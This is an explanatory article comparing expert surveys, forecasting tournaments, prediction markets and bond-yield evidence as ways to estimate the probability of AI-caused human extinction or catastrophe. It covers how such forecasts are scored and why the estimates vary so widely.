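# Measuring AI catastrophe risk without market prices: expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets compared

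## What is being estimated, and how is a forecast scored?

AI catastrophe risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Insurers and safety engineers usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened before. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers instead ask people for their probabilities through expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. The answers range from well under 1% to about 50%, partly because people are answering different questions.

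In public debate, such an estimate is called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday from AI. People use the term for different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, as giving a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Because Amodei's estimate could include futures in which most people are still alive, comparing the two figures doesn't show which man is more worried.

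### The events

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all in studies that allow for a small number of survivors. The best-known tournament on the subject set that threshold at 5,000 people. Extinction is a much stricter condition than mass death. According to a Scientific American article, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A nuclear war started by an AI would be cataclysmic, according to the same article, but some people would probably survive.

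Forecasting researchers have settled on defining a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. With a little over 8 billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths. This threshold excludes even the hypothetical great-power war described in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which is fought with nuclear and biological weapons in the 2030s and kills 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of World War II.

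Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It need not involve any deaths, which makes it the hardest of these events to recognise from outside. Philosophers class both disempowerment and extinction as existential risks. The usual definition of an existential risk, which the review *Extinction of the human species* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a threat of premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. The word "premature" matters because extinction is bound to come some day, which is partly why Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler definition of an existential catastrophe as the extinction of humanity.

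Other studies set the bar much lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, which it defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of a threshold of 10% of humanity, and $100 billion is roughly five times the cybercrime losses that the FBI counted in 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years, but these figures are not estimates of the chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

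How much the threshold matters shows up best when the same people answer at two levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe at the 10% threshold by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. (The 62% had no such condition attached, so the comparison is a little loose, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of that size.)

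### One history, four questions

In one hypothetical case, a sect uses an AI system in 2061 to design a virus that kills an eighth of humanity in two years. The survivors rebuild and stay in charge of their own affairs. A forecasting question about AI catastrophe needs to specify whether this counts as a catastrophe and whether AI caused it.

A forecast such as "5%" is meaningful only if the question specifies the event, the deadline and the role AI must play in causing it. Suppose an AI system does what its users want and contributes to the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, but not extinction, between 2050 and 2100. A question about whether at least 10% of humanity will die by 2100, with AI anywhere in the chain of causes, would resolve yes. It would resolve no if the deadline were 2050 or if the event were extinction. It would probably also resolve no if the deaths had to result from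 people's inability to control an AI system, because the system did what its users wanted. Someone who foresaw this whole history would therefore be right to answer 100% to the first version of the question and 0% to the versions that resolve no.

Real surveys vary in these ways. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The plainest version gave "future AI advances" as the cause and set no deadline. Another added "within the next 100 years". The third gave the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems, which excludes the case of the sect and its virus. All three combine extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 5% doesn't show how much of that probability is for extinction.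 AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the survey, reports medians of 5% or 10% for all three wordings and correctly infers that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

The answers also depend on who is asked and when. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a close variant of the plainest question. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, while the median among AI researchers had been 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, their question included an added parenthesis, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two polls.

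### Surveys, tournaments and markets

An expert survey is the simplest of the three methods. Researchers send questions to people they consider knowledgeable about the subject and report the median or mean answer. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Respondents typically answer alone, and any payment is for taking part, regardless of how carefully they answer. Some surveys are more elaborate. The MIT researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions in waves to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

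In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities on a fixed list of questions, the organisers score them, and the better forecasters win money or standing. The field often includes superforecasters, generalists chosen for a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for entries to the main tournament on human extinction, promised teams that combined superforecasters with subject experts, and questions at three ranges: under 3 years, 10 years, and 30 years or more. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants had to argue as well as forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers tried out bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.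 The second bonus is a form of intersubjective scoring, which rewards people based on others' answers instead of the outcome.

A prediction market takes its forecast from the price of a contract rather than from a panel. An exchange lists a contract that pays, say, $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 30 cents, observers read that as a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Anyone the exchange admits can trade, and their reward is whatever profit they make from other traders. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by the head of a company that supplies AI forecasters reports that the two large public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month. About 90% of the volume on Kalshi is sports betting. The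 AI contracts are a few dozen markets with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date. A contract on extinction would have the further problem that traders who correctly bet on it could not collect their winnings.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred different questions and about 70 of the events happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. Because calibration depends on frequency, it can only be a property of a batch of forecasts.

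A good score has to reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest is equally well calibrated if it rains at those rates, and far more informative.

The usual choice is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the stated probability as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one question is (f − o)², and the forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. In the rainy town the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles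 every figure.)

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they really believe. The algebra is short. Someone believes the probability is p but reports r. Their expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when r = p. A penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, would not have this property. It would be unusable for rare events, because someone who believed in a 3% chance of disaster would do best to report 0%.

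Now apply the score to extinction. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters gave a probability of about 0.4% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the domain experts, people chosen for knowledge of the subject, gave 3%. These are the possible scores:

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4% | 0.000016 | 0.992 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 |
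| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better than the experts' by 0.000884. The scores of two people who give 60% and 61% to an ordinary event that then happens differ by 0.0079, about nine times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* likewise says that survival in one timeline would be little evidence for either side.

Survival is weak evidence about which of two low forecasts is right. A forecaster who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.4% gave survival a probability of 0.996, and one who put it at 3% gave it 0.97. The ratio is 1.027, so by Bayes' rule an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should end up favouring the lower forecast by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 113 independent questions with the same two forecasts, if none of the events happened.

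The incentive to think hard is just as weak. Someone who believes 3% but carelessly writes 0.4% raises their expected Brier score by 0.026², or 0.000676. If a full point were worth $10,000, they would lose $6.76 on average. This is why Karger and colleagues list the choice of scoring rule among the problems that a tournament on existential risk has to solve. A logarithmic rule, under which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates small probabilities more, but the gap is large only if the event occurs. In that case, the penalty is 5.5 for a forecast of 0.4% and 3.5 for a forecast of 3%.

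### Why catastrophe is hard to score

Every method faces three difficulties: the event has no precedent, the outcome is known only long after the forecast, and an extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts or pay the forecasters.

An election forecaster can start from the results of earlier elections and later check a series of forecasts against what happened. Neither is possible for a catastrophe caused by AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration even on the less extreme question of when artificial general intelligence (systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) will arrive. The paper discloses that language models drafted most of its text under human review, but its conclusion is hard to dispute and applies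 with more force to extinction. Good calibration on elections and oil prices may or may not carry over to extinction, and no track record yet shows which.

Another problem is that most people who make forecasts about the year 2100 will die before those forecasts can be scored. Karger and colleagues treat rapid feedback as a condition for learning. They also have a more practical worry that by the time a question about a disaster resolves, it may be too late to prevent the disaster.

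The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but this fails for extinction because a forecast can be scored only if humanity survives. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p and reports r therefore expects a penalty of (1 − p)r², which is smallest at r = 0 whatever p is. A forecaster who cares only about the score should report that extinction is impossible, even one who privately thinks it likely.

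## Can the risk be read from bond yields and other asset prices?

Someone who buys a 30-year bond gives up spending now to spend in 30 years, and the bond is worth nothing to them if humanity is extinct by then. The chance investors assign to extinction should therefore affect what they will pay for the bond. If economists could extract that chance from the price, they would have an estimate backed by trillions of dollars of investments, without having to ask anyone for a forecast.

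Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the best-known attempt in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should be high if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. But these rates were low. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, and in 2021 the United Kingdom had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Either investors saw no great chance of these outcomes over those decades, or the bond market was badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of fast growth weren't showing up in interest rates.

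### Why growth and extinction both raise the rate

Both expectations make saving less attractive, because people have no use for savings if they expect to be dead next year and little use for them if they expect to be ten times richer. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, the interest rate rises.

To get a formula, take someone deciding whether to spend $1 today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Lending gives them 1 + r dollars next year, but they value each of those dollars less than a dollar today:

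- They are impatient, which divides the value of next year's dollar by 1 + ρ.
- Humanity may be extinct by then. If the yearly chance of this (the extinction hazard) is δ, the value shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ.
- They will probably be richer, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value shrinks by a factor of (1 + g)^−γ. The number γ, which economists call relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. At γ = 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much.

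People will lend more or less until the last dollar they lend is worth exactly as much to them as the last dollar they spend:

1 = (1 + r)(1 − δ)(1 + g)^−γ / (1 + ρ).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

r = ρ + δ + γg.

This is a version of the Ramsey rule. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the post, includes the extinction hazard in ρ.

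Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2, growth is 1.5% and there is no risk of extinction. The real rate is then 4%. If investors come to believe in an extinction hazard of 1% a year, the rate rises to 5%. If they instead come to believe that growth will be 2%, the rate also rises to 5%. An economist who sees only the rate can't tell which belief changed.

The same problem is more striking in the 2023 post's fuller model. It uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for when transformative AI will arrive, with a yearly chance of 2% at first and 4% later. If the AI does what people want, the economy grows by 30% a year, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. With a 15% chance of the bad outcome, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without the prospect of such AI. When Chow and colleagues varied the chance of the bad outcome from 0% to 100%, the rate moved only from 5.8% to 6.3%.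 The model assumes γ = 1, so after ten years of 30% growth people are almost 14 times richer and value an extra dollar at about 7% of what it was worth before. Savings would be worth nothing to them if they were dead, so both outcomes reduce the incentive to save by similar amounts.

### Disasters that leave survivors

The formula covers extinction but not a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which can move the rate in the opposite direction. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect ordinary disaster risk to lower real rates, because people save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) draw the same distinction in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* If a safe bond still pays out when everyone is poorer, that payment is especially valuable.

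Suppose a disaster kills 10% of people and cuts the survivors' consumption by 30%, while the government keeps paying its debts. At γ = 2, a survivor values an extra dollar at 1/0.7², or 2.04 times its old value. A saver has a 90% chance of surviving, so a dollar in that future is worth 1.84 times as much to them as a dollar in an ordinary one. A 1% yearly chance of this disaster would lower the real rate by about 0.84 points, whereas a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by 1 point. If investors expected both risks at those odds, the rate would rise by only about 0.16 points.

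Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, as the disaster does. If growth has variance Var, the formula gains a term of −γ²Var/2. News about AI that raises expected growth but makes growth much harder to predict could therefore lower the rate.

In some cases, growth doesn't raise the rate at all. Chow and colleagues mention that this can happen if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if new inventions keep an extra dollar as useful as ever. Extinction risk would still raise the rate in both cases.

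The evidence for the growth term is reasonable. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, which Chow and colleagues blame on poor measures of expected inflation. They revised the paper in June 2026, and according to Andrews and Farboodi, the revision still reports the positive relationship and treats growth and existential risk as having the same effect on rates.

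For the extinction term, Chow and colleagues searched for studies of existential risk and real interest rates and found essentially none. Their best evidence comes from how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that Americans who thought nuclear war was more likely during the Cold War saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider that work severely limited.

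### How big would the signal be?

Even if the formula is exactly right, most forecasters' estimates are too small to see in bond yields. The 2022 tournament's figures for extinction from AI were 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from domain experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 0.005% and 0.04% a year, which would add roughly 0.5 and 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the real rate.

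The US 30-year real rate rose by about 200 basis points during 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute this mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Their model also gives a rate of 2.8% without transformative AI, while the actual rate was 1.6%. That error of 120 basis points is 30 times the effect of the experts' 3% extinction risk on the rate. At γ = 2, a change of 0.02 percentage points in expected yearly growth would have the same effect as that risk, and nobody forecasts growth over several decades that precisely.

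A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years works out to about 74 basis points a year, enough to show up in real interest rates. Low real rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't collectively believe the risk is that high, but they don't help in deciding between 0.38% and 3%, the estimates that forecasters disagree about.

### Would people who expect doom borrow and spend?

The argument assumes that people act on their fears, and critics doubt that they do. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. At a real interest rate of 0%, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay, so they should want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

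The critics say that hardly anyone seems to live like this, and there may be a good reason. Someone who thinks doom is likely can still plan for the futures in which humanity survives, where they will have to repay their debts. A card player who is losing reasons the same way, assuming that the cards that could still save the game are coming, since otherwise nothing they do matters.

This isn't quite right as advice, because the card player cares only about the final result, whereas a person enjoys money spent this year whether or not humanity survives the next. It may well describe how people behave, though. The evidence from Malawi doesn't settle whether it does, because people who fear for their own lives may behave differently from people who fear for everyone's.

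Most people's estimates of the risk give them little reason to borrow and spend more. Someone who owes $100,000 and believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.04% a year gains about $40 a year from the chance of never having to repay. Only people with very high estimates would have a strong reason to go on a spending spree, and lenders won't let many of them borrow large sums for decades without collateral.

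Investors could also sell long-term bonds short, which makes money if interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has publicly said he did this. But a short seller profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still a market. People with the most alarming view, that extinction will come suddenly, therefore have no reason to make this trade and move the price.

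### Why comparing two prices doesn't help

Economists often infer what investors believe by comparing the prices of different assets. For example, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds gives a rough estimate of expected inflation. Andrews and Farboodi show that this method can't measure the risk of extinction when both assets pay out on the same date, because their relative price doesn't move with that risk.

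In standard theory, the price of an asset is the average of what it pays in each possible future, weighted by how much investors today value a dollar in that future. Write the weight as M and the payment as Y, so that the price is E[MY]. After extinction M is zero, because nobody is left to want the money. Only the futures with survivors contribute, and the price is

P(survival) × E[MY | survival].

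A second asset that pays Y′ on the same date has the same P(survival) in its price. When an economist divides one price by the other, that factor cancels and leaves

E[MY | survival] / E[MY′ | survival].

Suppose two bonds due in 2050 would cost $60 and $40 if everyone were sure that humanity would survive until then. With a 1% chance of extinction before 2050, they would cost $59.40 and $39.60, and with a 30% chance, $42 and $28. The risk lowers both prices by the same proportion, so their ratio is always 1.5. The same is true of any payments due at the same time, whether they depend on inflation, oil prices or the fate of a particular company. The price of a contract that pays only if humanity goes extinct wouldn't reveal the risk either, since the contract is worth nothing however likely extinction is.

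The chance of survival affects only the overall level of prices and the relative prices of payments due at different dates. Both also depend on impatience and expected growth, so the causes are again hard to tell apart. An AI that made everyone so rich that extra money stopped mattering would also set M to zero, and would affect prices exactly as extinction would.

### Bond yields around AI releases

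Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields change when news about AI arrives, so they don't have to explain the level of yields. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Other news also moves yields on those dates, but its effects should roughly average out if it has no systematic connection with AI releases.

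Long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outsiders often had early access to the models, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds.

A release can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts without betting money. They used the median forecast for the arrival of general AI, which the Metaculus question defines by a set of tests, including a demanding Turing test and robotic skills. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17.

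With so few events, the pattern could be luck. One test replaces the release dates with random dates from the same calendar year, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one. Another keeps the release dates and shifts the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it must exclude the releases after early July 2025. The table gives the p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields.

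| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the AI forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it further away | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and patchy for the longer one. A further test, which compares the size of each change in yields with the size of the change in the Metaculus forecast, shows the same pattern. The rank correlation for ten-year inflation-linked bonds is 0.61 in the shorter window and 0.22 in the longer one, where it is no longer significant. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, which is reassuring because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse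 could also have moved yields. Leaving out certain sets of two or three releases can make the result statistically insignificant but does not reverse its direction.

The fall is surprising because faster progress should have raised yields if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction. To interpret it, Andrews and Farboodi apply a more detailed version of the formula above to inflation-linked bonds. The average release lowered their measure of interest rates more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points. If the cause was lower expected growth, expected yearly growth fell by 0.049 points (0.098 divided by γ = 2). If the cause was a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, the yearly chance fell by the full 0.098 points. Changes in uncertainty about growth appear to have played little part.

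The extinction interpretation is hard to believe. If the chance of extinction implied by the experts' 3% had dropped to zero overnight, yields would have fallen by 4 basis points, yet the average release supposedly lowered them by more than twice that. Over 30 releases, the fall adds up to 2.93 percentage points a year. Unless investors' estimates rose again between releases, investors in November 2022 must have put the yearly chance of extinction beyond the next ten years at 2.93% or more, which is about 59% over three decades. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

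They also have direct evidence that changing beliefs about extinction or abundance cannot fully explain the bond price movements. Around the releases, ordinary long-term government bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity. A change in the chance of survival would not have changed their relative price. The shift suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation. It is only marginally significant from the nine-year maturity onwards, but it gets stronger for longer bonds.

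### Other explanations for the fall

The result depends heavily on which models are included. The main sample consists of proprietary models, which customers can use but not download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release, as before, but rose by roughly 10 around the median open release. When both kinds were combined, the net change was about zero.

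Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts for general AI move in similar ways around releases of both. If investors were reacting to the prospect of extinction or explosive growth, it is hard to see why yields would rise around open releases and fall around closed ones. Björkegren suggests that investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or to how much firms will need to borrow to use it. He also acknowledges that the release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements. The evidence for the rise around open models is weaker, since he can't distinguish it from the prevailing trend in some of his checks. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, the pattern remained but was less statistically significant.

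The economist Caleb Maresca also focuses on who profits. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he models an economy in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. The work of people who hold safe bonds may lose value, so they expect to be poorer and want to save more, even as the economy booms. In this model, investors could be confident of an AI boom without bond yields rising.

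A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and expecting the technology raises interest rates substantially beforehand. The same economist derived opposite effects on interest rates from two reasonable-looking sets of assumptions. Inferring beliefs about AI from interest rates therefore requires first deciding which set is closer to the truth.

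Two more explanations don't require any change in beliefs about extinction. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom enriches households that save much of any extra wealth, and that their demand for safe assets pushes yields down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, PIMCO also expects precautionary saving and better public finances to lower rates in the medium term, although it manages bond funds and has an interest in people believing this. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested the fiscal explanation. If it were right, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but they found no clear pattern.

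None of these accounts easily explains why yields fell on good news about AI progress but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the bad news wasn't really bad. On a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, even the 13 disappointing releases raised the forecast by 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for the other 17.

### Share prices

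The high valuations of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates as a measure of what investors expect. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless while an AI boom would raise profits, so the two outcomes push interest rates in the same direction but share prices in opposite directions. Even the effect of a boom alone on share prices is unclear, because it would also raise interest rates and so reduce what future profits are worth today. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting movement in either the S&P 500 or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the 30 releases.

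AI shares could also be expensive because investors are afraid. In the model of Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy richer but leaves the typical household poorer, because machines take over its work. The household would like to insure itself by owning a piece of whatever replaces it. Much of that wealth is out of reach, in founders' stakes, unlisted companies and companies that don't exist yet. Publicly traded AI shares are the only partial hedge available, so investors bid them up. (AI agents wrote everything after the preface. In the preface, Chen acknowledges several errors, including a flawed proposition about households blocking AI development, but the valuation results don't depend on it.)

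In this model, the risk of extinction makes AI shares less useful as a hedge, because a payoff is worthless to investors who are dead. With a 1% yearly chance of the leap and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times, a ratio of 2.0. If one leap in five ends in extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, and the ratio to 1.7. That is a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction, five times what the experts' 3% implies. But a 0.8% yearly chance of a leap that never causes extinction gives similar figures, 21.2 and 12.3, and the same ratio of 1.7. An investor therefore could not tell from those share prices whether the risk of extinction was substantial or zero.

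## What do surveys and panels of experts say, and what distorts their answers?

Expert polls about advanced AI predate the systems people now worry about. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" being developed by about 2040 to 2050. Researchers have since asked more directly about catastrophe, in large surveys, Delphi studies and standing panels.

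### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to everyone who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues and whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. It paid $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people replied.

The plainest of the survey's three questions about extinction or disempowerment set no deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%.

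AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed |
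| Median, plainest question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, plainest question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10%, all three questions | about 47% | 51% |

The doubling is mostly an effect of round numbers. Respondents favour 5% and 10% over the figures in between, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share rose by only about four percentage points between the two waves. One of the three questions already had a median of 10% in 2023, when 51% of the people who answered it gave at least 10%.

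A shift of four points would probably be more than chance if both waves were random samples, but neither was, and a smaller proportion of people replied the second time. The upper end of the distribution may be more informative than the median. In December 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance, so the upper quartile was about 25%.

The estimates have not risen steadily. In every wave up to 2023, AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% each time. The share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues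 asked researchers who had published at two of the same conferences about the same outcomes, and the median for the worst one was 2%.

Since 2022, between about two-fifths and half of the researchers who replied have put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, which is a safer summary than any of these medians.

### The MIT Delphi study

Participants in a Delphi study read each other's reasons between rounds, which respondents to a mass survey never do. Delphi participants also answer anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public.

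Two research groups at MIT ran three such rounds in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 participants came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. They rated 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to weapons and cyberattacks, on a severity scale from one to five. Five meant "catastrophic", defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030.

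Any one of the three conditions is enough, and the second is not hard to meet, since $100 billion is about a third of 1% of US annual output. Even when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, they put all 24 risks above 5% and some above 10%. Those above 10% included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The low threshold for losses helps explain why the last two were included, because they could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

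A known weakness of Delphi studies is that people may drift towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's answer. This panel showed little sign of that. After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the experts still disagreed about what to worry about most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists of top three concerns.

### The standing panel

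The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, with superforecasters and members of the public as comparison groups. The experts include computer scientists, people who work at AI companies, economists and policy researchers. A panel has two advantages over a series of separate surveys. The respondents are largely the same in each wave, so when the median moves, it is probably because people changed their minds. Many questions also have near deadlines, such as how much cybercrime the FBI will report for 2026, so the institute can later check how well the panel's members forecast.

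The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the threshold of 10% of humanity. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe of this size a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures are not conditional on a particular speed of AI progress.

Spread over the years they cover, the three medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.07% up to 2030, 0.09% from then to 2050, and 0.06% in the second half of the century. That is surprisingly flat. Someone who expects AI to become far more powerful might expect the yearly risk to climb steeply, or to climb and then fall once people have learned to control the technology. The median expert's answers show hardly any of this. (Medians for different dates can come from different people, so no single expert need hold this view.)

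The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

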